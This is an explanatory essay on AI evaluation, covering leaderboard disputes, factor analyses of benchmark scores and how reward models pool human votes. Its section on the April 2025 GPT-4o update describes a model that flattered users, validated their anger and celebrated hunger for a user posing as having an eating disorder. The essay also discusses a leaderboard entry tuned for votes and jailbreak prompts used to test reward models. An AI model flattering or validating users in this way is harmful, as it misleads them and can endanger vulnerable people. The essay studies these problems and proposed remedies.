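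The dispute is mainly about the size of the effect. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects a suggested boost of more than 100 points, which came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. It puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. A rough calculation supports the smaller figure. A score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest score among 50 equally good versions would be about 14 points too high on average.

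Eleven points changes the win rate by less than two percentage points, but on the September 2026 ranking it would have covered most of the gap between first and tenth place. LMArena promised to let every developer test several versions. If a developer tested more than ten in parallel, LMArena promised to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

The two sides also disagreed about how much training on Arena's data helps a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported a gain of up to 112%. LMArena replied that the experiment had measured performance on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with an LLM judge, not human votes.

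LMArena's calculation accounts for luck, but private versions also differ in ways that voters care about. If a developer tries 27 styles and keeps the most popular, that style will also be popular in new votes, because people on Arena really prefer it. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. That model may or may not be the best for other purposes, depending on why people preferred it.

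Meta's Llama 4 entry in April 2025 was such a case. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (Willison, 2025). Arena then published more than 2,000 of its comparisons, added the version Meta had released publicly, and tightened its rules. It has a commercial interest in the trust of developers as well as the public. Its paid evaluation service, whose customers include AI labs, was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

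## Benchmark scores: one general ability or several

Arena's votes reflect both ability and style. Most benchmarks don't need voters, because a program can check the answers. If one model came first on every benchmark, it would be more capable than the others, but if the order changes from one benchmark to another, the models have different strengths, which experts can weigh differently.

Benchmarks tend to rank models in a similar order, even when they test different categories of ability. A rank correlation measures how similarly two benchmarks order the same models, with 1 meaning an identical order. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

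### Finding the dimensions behind the scores

Principal component analysis, the method behind the coffee cuppers' preference map, starts by putting all the benchmarks on the same scale. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If the first component has a positive weight on every benchmark, models that score high on it tend to do well on all of them. Researchers call such a component a general factor.

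The first component's share of the variation depends on how closely the benchmarks correlate. If k benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, then

share of the first component = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

The largest component explains 1/12, or 8%, of the variance in scores if 12 benchmarks are unrelated, and 9.69/12, or 81%, if every pair correlates at 0.79. Even random numbers have a largest component, so analysts often run a parallel analysis. They generate random tables of the same size and keep only the benchmark components that are larger than the random ones.

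Factor analysis is similar to principal component analysis, but it splits each benchmark's variation into a part shared with other benchmarks and a part unique to that benchmark, which includes measurement error. It looks for dimensions only in the shared part, so its percentages are not comparable with those from principal components.

Neither method explains why scores rise together. Models may have one underlying ability, or many separate abilities that developers improve at the same time.

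### Epoch AI's "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single capability score. The index combined 39 benchmarks at the time, and Epoch AI has since expanded it to 59.

The first component captured about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, whether a benchmark tested graduate-level science, software repair or games. The second component was only borderline in a parallel analysis. These were its largest weights:

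| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
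| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if it is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than its general ability suggests. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, were all from OpenAI. A colleague who saw the component said, "it's Claude", and the author named it "Claudiness".

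The name makes the dimension sound better established than it is. Many scores were missing, and Epoch filled the gaps with weighted averages from the five most similar models, which may have made models from the same family look more alike than they are. The colleague also noticed the pattern in the results rather than predicting it. A stronger test would calculate the weights from older models and check whether newer Claude models still score high on the dimension. The models in the November 2026 argument would suit this test, since they all came out after the analysis.

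The author offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer can only improve a model at everything at once. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on each of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The author takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

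Lasting expert disagreement is easier to explain in a contingent world, where developers with different priorities produce models with different strengths, than in a deep world, where the more capable model would be ahead on almost any task.

### One factor, but better predictions from three

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined a more uniform set of scores, from a leaderboard on which the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs every model under the same conditions. Zhu kept 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations from the July 2026 leaderboard, where a configuration is one model at one level of reasoning effort. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval, imitate paid work. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

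The benchmarks correlated at 0.79 on average, and no pair correlated negatively. The first principal component accounted for 79% of the variation, equivalent to 9.5 of the 12 benchmarks and close to the 81% that the formula gives. The second component accounted for the equivalent of 0.9 of a benchmark, less than the 1.6 that random tables can produce, so parallel analysis retained one factor.

Zhu also extracted three factors, more than the parallel analysis supported, to see how the shared variation would divide. The first accounted for 74.5% of that variation. Models' scores on this factor rose with release date, so Zhu subtracted each benchmark's trend over time and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 percentage points. The size of the drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval running from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5. Still, part of the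 general factor may reflect newer models being better at everything, which is real progress but doesn't help anyone choose between two models released in the same month.

Zhu then ran a different test, hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other 11, first with a single average and then with three factors. On the four benchmarks of paid work, the single average explained 77% of the variation and the three factors explained 81%. The mean squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. The typical error fell from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations.

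The improvement was slightly larger on the other eight benchmarks, so the extra information isn't specific to paid work. The improvement also depended on the prediction method. With two methods built from decision trees, three factors did much worse than a single average, raising the error by 0.23 and 0.18. Zhu gives more weight to the linear methods because they fitted the data better, and 96 cases are few for decision trees.

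The two results are compatible because a dimension can improve predictions even when it is too small to stand out from random data. Zhu concludes that a single index captures most of the differences between the models, but that leaderboards should keep reporting benchmarks separately.

A general factor describes only the kinds of test that went into it. Zhu's analysis could not have found Claudiness in full, because he left out the only benchmark with images, which too few models had scores on. The 12 that remained included no vision test to compare with the agentic ones. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) also obtained a general factor from ten standard benchmarks, but when they gave ten models tests adapted from neuropsychology, the models did consistently better with text than with pictures. On a task that involves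 searching boxes for hidden tokens, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the picture.

### Size, assumptions and practice

The general factor might also simply reflect model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks and found a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation. Larger models scored higher on it, and Kearns interprets it as a proxy for size. When he removed the part of each task's scores that size predicts, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of the correlation remained among models of similar size.

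Kearns then built a model in which size influences several capabilities. Three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation, and Kearns took this as evidence that the general factor was illusory. However, he got almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%) from a version that ignored size and only changed the scale, stretching differences near the top and bottom of each test. The change of scale must therefore have broken up the dominant factor. On Zhu's data, a similar change instead raised the first factor's share to 92%.

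Neither the number of factors nor their shares are settled. Kearns's parallel analysis retained five factors and Zhu's retained one, partly because Kearns's covered thousands of models and Zhu's covered 96, and small factors are easier to distinguish from chance in a larger sample.

Assumptions matter even more when most scores are missing. A September 2026 extension of the Epoch index rates every model on four abilities instead of one, and includes groups of people as test-takers. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and at first repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only once the calculation assumed that human experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on old ones. The four abilities were then abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and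 older question-answering tests. This version predicted held-out scores much better than a single index did, so the extra abilities are probably not all noise, but these four partly reflect the assumptions.

Differences between models may also come from practice. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compared 61 open models on 24 benchmarks, testing each model as released and again after training it on practice questions for each benchmark. Training raised the average agreement between benchmark rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, from 0.52 to 0.76. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks therefore agreed on an average of 76% of pairs before training and 88% after. The first component's share of the variation rose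 from 70% to 86%.

Much of the apparent specialisation therefore came from how well each model's original training had prepared it for a particular test. This fits a mixture of Epoch's two worlds, in which models differ mainly in one underlying potential and developers add further differences by choosing what to train on. Those added differences still matter to people comparing finished products, since a lawyer choosing between Claude and ChatGPT, for example, cannot give both the same extra training first.

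The result may not carry over to the best models. None of the models in the study had more than 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and most of the tests were multiple-choice. The largest model also had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and different tests are more likely to rank models in the same order when the models are so unequal.

### Why the best models can still trade places

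Experts argue about the leading models rather than all released models, and the gap between the top models is shrinking, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Correlations fall when the items become more alike, as with wines of similar quality. Statisticians call this effect restriction of range.

Suppose that two benchmarks correlate at r across all models, and that both have a standard deviation of 1. A model's score on the second benchmark is then r times its score on the first, plus a remainder with variance 1 − r². Now keep only a group of models whose spread on the first benchmark is u times as wide. The part of the second score that follows the first shrinks to a variance of r²u², but the remainder is as large as before. The correlation in the smaller group is therefore

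r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

With Zhu's average of 0.79 and a spread one quarter as wide, this is 0.1975 / 0.644 = 0.31. The last column below uses the bell-curve formula from the wine competitions to calculate how often the two benchmarks would put a random pair of models in the same order.

| Spread on the first benchmark | Correlation | Same order for a pair of models |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 0.79 | 79% |
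| Half as wide | 0.54 | 68% |
| A quarter as wide | 0.31 | 60% |

The calculation assumes the two scores have a straight-line relationship, with equal scatter among weak and strong models. Both assumptions fail when the best models score near 100%, because the ceiling flattens the line and reduces the scatter. The formula is also meant for ordinary correlations, whereas Zhu's 0.79 is an average of rank correlations. It also assumes that we select models by their scores on the first benchmark. If we instead select models with similar general ability, both benchmarks lose part of their shared variation, and the correlation falls further, to 0.19. The first of 12 components would then account for only 26% of the variation, even though the models and tests had not changed.

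A general factor can therefore be very strong without the leading model being better at everything. Suppose a single factor produces all the correlations of 0.79 among 12 benchmarks, and the rest of each benchmark score varies independently. The table shows how often model A would beat model B, depending on A's lead in general ability, measured in standard deviations across all models.

| A's lead in general ability | A wins a given benchmark | A wins all 12 |
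|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 3% |
| 1 | 91% | 34% |
| 2 | 99.7% | 96% |

Nobody who saw the scores would argue for model B if it were two standard deviations behind model A overall, but if the gap were only half a standard deviation, B would almost always score higher than A on at least one benchmark.

Some of B's wins would be due to luck. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly on a 200-question benchmark has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a two-point lead could easily disappear with different questions. Testing the same models on new questions of the same kind would separate luck from lasting differences.

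### Models of the same period

There are few direct measurements for models released at about the same time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) grouped models by release date and compared their scores on four older tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
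| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The decline could mean that leading models were becoming more alike in general ability, or that they were starting to specialise. Krakauer favours specialisation, because models trained to reason step by step appeared in the last period. But a correlation of 0.43 from four models is consistent with a true value anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.98, so the last two rows may differ only by chance.

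Krakauer also removed the general factor from five benchmarks and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. He reads this as a sign of specialised abilities beneath the general one, but most of the negative correlation follows mathematically from removing the general factor. Once a model's overall level is fixed, being above that level on one test means being below it on others. With five equally weighted benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science at 0.59, and school arithmetic with short coding tasks at 0.53, though these figures are based on only 19 models.

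*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) found closer links. Across 34 leading models from ten developers, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, correlated at 0.72 with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. In a smaller set of 23 models, the correlation was 0.65. Most of the 34 models dated from 2025 or later, but their software scores still ranged from 42% to 81%, a much wider gap than the one between models competing for first place. With such a correlation, a model that scores 80% on software repair is probably better at science than one that scores 45%, but the correlation is little help in choosing between models at 79% and 81%.

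The small number of leading models limits the precision of any such study. If the true correlation among five of them were 0.31, the measured value could easily fall anywhere between −0.8 and 0.9. Comparing models within one release window, as Zhu advises, removes the effect of general progress but leaves very few models to compare.

Older open models provide larger samples. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) used a public leaderboard of 4,576 models with six benchmarks. Across all the models, scores on MATH, a mathematics test, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, had a correlation of about 0.5. In a subset of 188 mostly large and well-known models, the correlation was −0.64. Restriction of range alone cannot produce this reversal, because under the formula for it, a correlation can shrink but not change sign. Model size did not explain the reversal either, since adjusting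 for size within the subset barely changed the correlation. Sha and Zhao suggest that selection or different styles of training may be responsible. For example, if models became well known for high total scores, some would have reached those totals through mathematics and others through reasoning, which could make the correlation negative.

Sha and Zhao also measured the effective number of dimensions in the scores for groups of 500 models. A value of 1 means a pure general factor, and 6 means six equal dimensions. The number was 2.65 among the weakest models, fell to 1.40 among fairly strong ones and rose again to 2.52 among the strongest. They think the rise reflects more varied training approaches among the leading models.

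Small differences between models' score profiles can decide which model ranks first. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks, and the top model under equal weights lost first place in 38% of them. When the weights were close to equal, it lost first place in 12%. Across all the sets, 23 different models ranked first at least once. The top model under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics. Raters who weight the benchmarks differently could therefore choose different winners from the same scores, even if there is a strong general factor and they all read the scores correctly. Real raters' weights are unlikely to be random, so 38% is not an estimate of how often experts disagree.

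### From benchmark scores to human votes

Benchmark scores do predict how people vote on average. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), also by Zhu, compares a single capability score with the Arena ranks of 69 models. The correlation is −0.70, which is negative only because the best model has rank 1. Among models with a quarter of the spread in capability, the same formula would give a correlation of about −0.24. The more capable of two such models would then rank higher on Arena only about 58% of the time.

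Average verdicts on whole pieces of work are also predictable. GDPval's scores on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard come from pairwise judgments, and Zhu's three factors explained 88% of their variation. But nobody appears to have shown that experts disagree along the same dimensions found in benchmark scores.

Claudiness contrasts a model's performance on agentic tasks with its performance on vision and hard mathematics, so it may explain why people who do different work prefer different models. But two people who disagree about the same essay must be reacting to something else, such as its accuracy, structure or tone.

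A direct test would need raters who each vote on many pairs of models, with some tasks in common. For each pair, researchers could calculate the gap between the models in general ability and the gap in the second dimension, then estimate how strongly each gap influences a given rater:

log-odds that the rater prefers A = a × (general gap) + b × (second gap)

If the second dimension divides experts, b should vary from rater to rater, and each rater's b should be similar when estimated from either half of their votes. If b varies when raters bring their own tasks but not when they share tasks, their different work explains the division. If b is close to zero for everyone and raters still have stable favourites, they are responding to something the benchmarks do not measure.

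## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and training on pooled preferences

Developers use people's preferences to train models as well as to compare them. In April 2025, OpenAI trained a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, partly on users' ratings of its answers. Users liked the new version in trials, but some expert testers felt something was wrong with it. OpenAI released it anyway, found that it flattered people excessively, and withdrew it within days.

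OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* came out the week OpenAI withdrew the update, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with more technical detail. Sycophancy here means agreeing with or praising users when they need a correction.

### How the update reached users

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect how the finished model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data.

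Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who asks about a business plan may click thumbs-up for praise and learn only months later that the plan was bad.

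The automatic test results were generally good, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

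Experienced staff also talk to each new model before release, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some of them said that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI says the testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises the same investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone called the model too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. That is a much clearer warning, and managers can act on a specific diagnosis more easily than on a vague feeling.

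Users in the trial had responded well, so OpenAI decided not to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone. It finished the rollout on 25 April. Besides complimenting users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In an example that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits to Bloomberg, a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT responded by celebrating hunger.

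OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, recruit volunteers for early testing and offer several default personalities, because "a single default can't capture every preference".

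### What one case can show

The users and the testers were judging different things. A user's thumbs-up applies to one answer, and praise for one business plan may be deserved. A tester who submits ten plans of varying quality and gets praise for all of them can tell that the praise doesn't depend on quality.

A pooled measure can therefore miss something that a few experts notice, however many people contribute to it. But this case doesn't show that experts are usually right when they object. It is well known because the release went badly. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and in its accounts it doesn't say how many testers objected to this one or how often testers had doubts about the others. If testers feel uneasy about one update in five regardless of quality, there was a 20% chance that they would feel uneasy about this one.

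Before every release, the company could ask testers whether to go ahead and what they expect to go wrong. After enough releases, it could learn how much weight to give such doubts by checking whether the updates testers opposed caused more trouble than the rest.

OpenAI made several changes at once, so the case also cannot show that the thumbs ratings caused the flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for the same tendency in three public datasets of human preferences. They used a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the Arena data, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, and only 1.5 in Community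 Alignment, whose creators recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values.

Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. But when users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the gap rose to 23.4 points in the Arena data, while it was −2.3 in Community Alignment. Votes can therefore reward flattery in the conversations where it does the most harm, though they don't always. Like Arena's votes, ChatGPT's thumbs ratings come from ordinary users judging answers to their own questions.

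### How a reward model learns from votes

Thumbs ratings judge one answer at a time, but the standard way to train a reward model uses pairwise comparisons. The reward model, usually a language model adapted to produce a number instead of text, scores both answers in each comparison. The gap between their scores gives the probability that a rater will choose A:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

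This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with each score as the logarithm of a strength. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Suppose it gives A a score of 1.0 and B a score of 0.5, which implies that raters will choose A 62% of the time. A vote for A then widens the gap a little, and a vote for B narrows it by more, because the model gave that vote a lower probability. If 60% of raters choose A, the two effects balance at a gap of 0.41. A leaderboard scores only the items that people have compared, but a reward model can also score new answers because it learns from the text of the answers.

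The reward model gives each answer one score because its input is only the prompt and the answer. Without information about who voted, it cannot score the same answer high for one person and low for another. A single number is also convenient for the next stage of training, which uses it to decide which of the chatbot's answers to make more likely.

That stage can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the formula for the ideal result of training:

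new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Developers limit how far training may move the chatbot from its starting point, and a higher β means a looser limit. Suppose the chatbot initially gives answers A and B equally often, and the gap between their scores is 0.41. With β = 1, the trained chatbot gives answer A 60% of the time, which matches the vote. With β = 5, it gives A 88% of the time. With β = 10, it gives A 98% of the time, so the 40% of people who prefer B would hardly ever see it, even though the reward model's scores accurately reflect the 60/40 split.

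### Five voters and three answers

With three or more answers, pooled votes can even put the majority's favourite in second place. Suppose three people rank three answers A, B, C, two people rank them B, C, A, and everyone votes on every pair. B gets seven votes and A gets six, although a majority ranks A first.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted strength |
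|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.51 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | 0.11 |

A beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, yet B gets the top score. The fitted strengths imply that A would win only 42% of its comparisons with B. If we remove C, A wins 60% of the remaining comparisons and comes first, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when a reward model learns from people with different preferences, its scores always rank answers by their average win rate against the other answers. This is equivalent to a voting method called the Borda count. That order sometimes matches the majority's choice and sometimes, as here, does not. This holds because, at the best fit, every answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one.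 If the model predicted too few wins for an answer overall, raising that answer's score would improve the fit, and if it predicted too many, lowering the score would. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores and the actual averages must be in the same order.

The result assumes unlimited votes, equal attention to every pair and a separate, freely chosen score for each answer. A real reward model calculates all its scores from the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, in a simple model of this kind, an answer that every rater prefers to another can still score lower.

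B's victory is arguably reasonable, since two of the five people put A last and nobody puts B last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, though critics object that it can favour bland ones. Other ways of using the votes would choose A. For example, many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training, which gives A two wins out of two.

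The dependence on C is harder to defend, because developers often generate the candidate answers with a language model, which may produce many versions of the same answer. If the five people also judged three paraphrases of B and considered all versions of B equally good, B's average win rate would fall to 0.58, while A's would stay at 0.6, putting A back in first place. The reward model's preference between A and B would have changed because of how often the language model wrote B.

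Pairwise votes also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for students from low-income families. If 80% of students lose 1 point from seeing this information and the other 20% gain 10, showing it raises the average benefit by 1.2 points but loses the vote by 80% to 20%. The GPT-4o update may have had a similar problem, with many users mildly enjoying the flattery and a few suffering serious harm.

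Pooling works much better if disagreement is only noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that when random errors affect all answers in the same way, the reward model ranks answers by their average value to people. So a developer who doesn't know whether raters disagree because of random error or because their tastes differ can't know whether the pooled scores are right.

### Which votes are preferences?

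Ghafouri and colleagues, who found the inconsistent ratings in PRISM, argue that developers should check whether people have preferences before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of response. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no opinion but answers because the form requires it. People form a constructed preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so it may change the next time they are asked. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the process, such as a confusing form or a careless reading. A genuine preference is a real attitude, though not always a firm one.

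The last column of this table classifies 44 cases from PRISM in which one person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points.

| Kind of response | Example | Proposed handling | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A routine greeting, rated 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 14 |
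| Measurement artefact | An answer that merely repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 | Fix the form or screen the raters | 4 |
| Genuine preference | An answer agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection, rated 63 and 85 | Train on it and preserve differences between people | 1 |

Ghafouri and colleagues looked only at people who had contradicted themselves, so these counts do not mean that genuine preferences are rare. They also used the content of an exchange to separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences, so their finding that all the inconsistent ratings of generic content were non-attitudes follows largely from their definition.

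Their other dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are. One person gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request worded differently. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

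Averaging therefore doesn't simply cancel out inconsistency here. But part of the link may come from the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent raters would also make a reward model stricter, and could exclude people who are sincerely more tolerant as well as people who are careless. Ghafouri and colleagues have not tested whether such filtering produces better reward models. They suggest that developers start by repeating a small subset of items, which would cost much less than checking every rating.

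### Scores for disputed answers

A reward model trained on a single score might do worst where people disagree. Jiang, Chai and colleagues tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), using open-ended requests such as writing a metaphor about time. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 votes on each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared the average human judgments with scores from six leading reward models, four LLM judges and 56 other language models.

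The correlations with human judgments dropped substantially for answers that people disagreed about and for answers of similar quality. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models may push a chatbot towards one answer when people consider several equally good.

Some of this drop would occur with any judge. Widely disputed answers tend to have averages near the middle of the scale, and correlations fall when items are more alike, as they did for wines and benchmarks. Those averages are also less precise because the individual ratings are spread out. A second group of 25 people could provide a fair comparison. If their averages still matched the first group's closely on the disputed answers, the reward models would be missing something that people share. If the two groups also matched poorly, a reward model could learn little from the average.

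### Predicting a range of scores

One remedy is to have the reward model predict how scores vary instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried two versions. The first gives each answer an average score and a spread, and the second gives a probability for each of several possible scores. They trained both on HH-RLHF, in which raters chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward models' input did not indicate which question the raters had answered.

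Siththaranjan and colleagues then used jailbreak prompts to test whether each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. They also checked how often each model agreed with people about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Votes used in training | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
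| One score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread, ranked by average | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, ranked by low end | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Several possible scores, ranked by average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Several possible scores, ranked by low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range of scores did not help by itself, and both versions that did so initially handled jailbreaks worse than the model that predicted a single score. Ranking answers by the bottom 1% of their predicted scores improved the results, because an answer then had to be acceptable under both standards. These figures measure only the reward models' choices, since Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a chatbot with those models.

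The method also detected that the votes mixed different standards, without needing labels for which standard each vote used. In the average-and-spread version, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when all the votes were about helpfulness, 77% when they were all about harmlessness, and only 53% when the two were mixed.

Ranking answers by the low end of their scores makes sense if the spread comes from real differences in what raters care about. If it comes from noise, the method penalises answers for being hard to judge. Even when the differences are real, it can give a small minority a veto. A frank answer to a medical question might help most readers and offend a few, and a chatbot trained this way would learn to avoid such answers.

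### Scoring each attribute separately

If developers know why raters disagree, they can collect separate feedback on each attribute. The first three rows of the table show the advantage. A reward model trained only on harmlessness almost always chose the safe answer, and one trained only on helpfulness was the best at judging helpfulness. A model trained on the mixed votes was worse at each task than the model trained only for that task. With separate scores, a developer can choose the weights openly. *AllotNet* (2026), which models moral choices about humanitarian aid, lists among existing remedies a more flexible version in which a "gate" adjusts the weights to the situation.

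This remedy assumes that raters see the same attributes and weight them differently. It won't help much if the ratings show a halo effect or if raters use the same word for different things. Someone also has to set the weights. OpenAI already combined separate signals for correctness, safety and popularity, but it still released the sycophantic update after a new signal shifted the balance between them.

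The definition of an attribute can also reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring rubrics for 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views. The researchers trained some copies of a small Llama model with LLM judges that used these rubrics, and other copies with rubrics that favoured the opposite of each value.

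For all 20 values, the copy trained towards the value inappropriately agreed with users more often than its counterpart. The average difference was small (39.9% against 36.9%), but it was 6 points for supportiveness and was still growing when training ended. The researchers had picked these values because they expected this effect, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Developers therefore need to test each definition and can't assume every pleasant-sounding attribute will cause the problem.

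### Models for groups and individuals

Another approach is to learn what each group or person prefers instead of looking for one ranking. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the preferences of different groups as separate goals and looks for models that cannot serve one group better without serving another worse. In the five-person example, this would rule out C, because everyone prefers B to C, but it would not settle the choice between A and B. A company could give each group its favourite if it knew which group each person belonged to.

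One comparison from each person can't reveal the groups, but Halpern and colleagues report that two can be enough to work out the mixture of preferences in a population, given some assumptions about how people choose. Learning a particular person's preferences takes many more.

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much easier it is to recognise an annotator from many examples than from one. The researchers trained a program to tell four annotators apart by how they labelled pairs of sentences and explained their choices. It was right 57% of the time from a single annotation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time from an average of 50. Explanations contain far more information than votes, so a reward model that learned only from one person's votes might need still more examples.

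Personal models depend on people having lasting preferences. If a person's votes are mostly noise, the model will learn accidental patterns. If their preferences depend on the task, the model may learn that a programmer likes short answers and then shorten an explanation of the programmer's medical results. If people choose wrong answers because they cannot spot the errors, the model will learn to make errors they find convincing.

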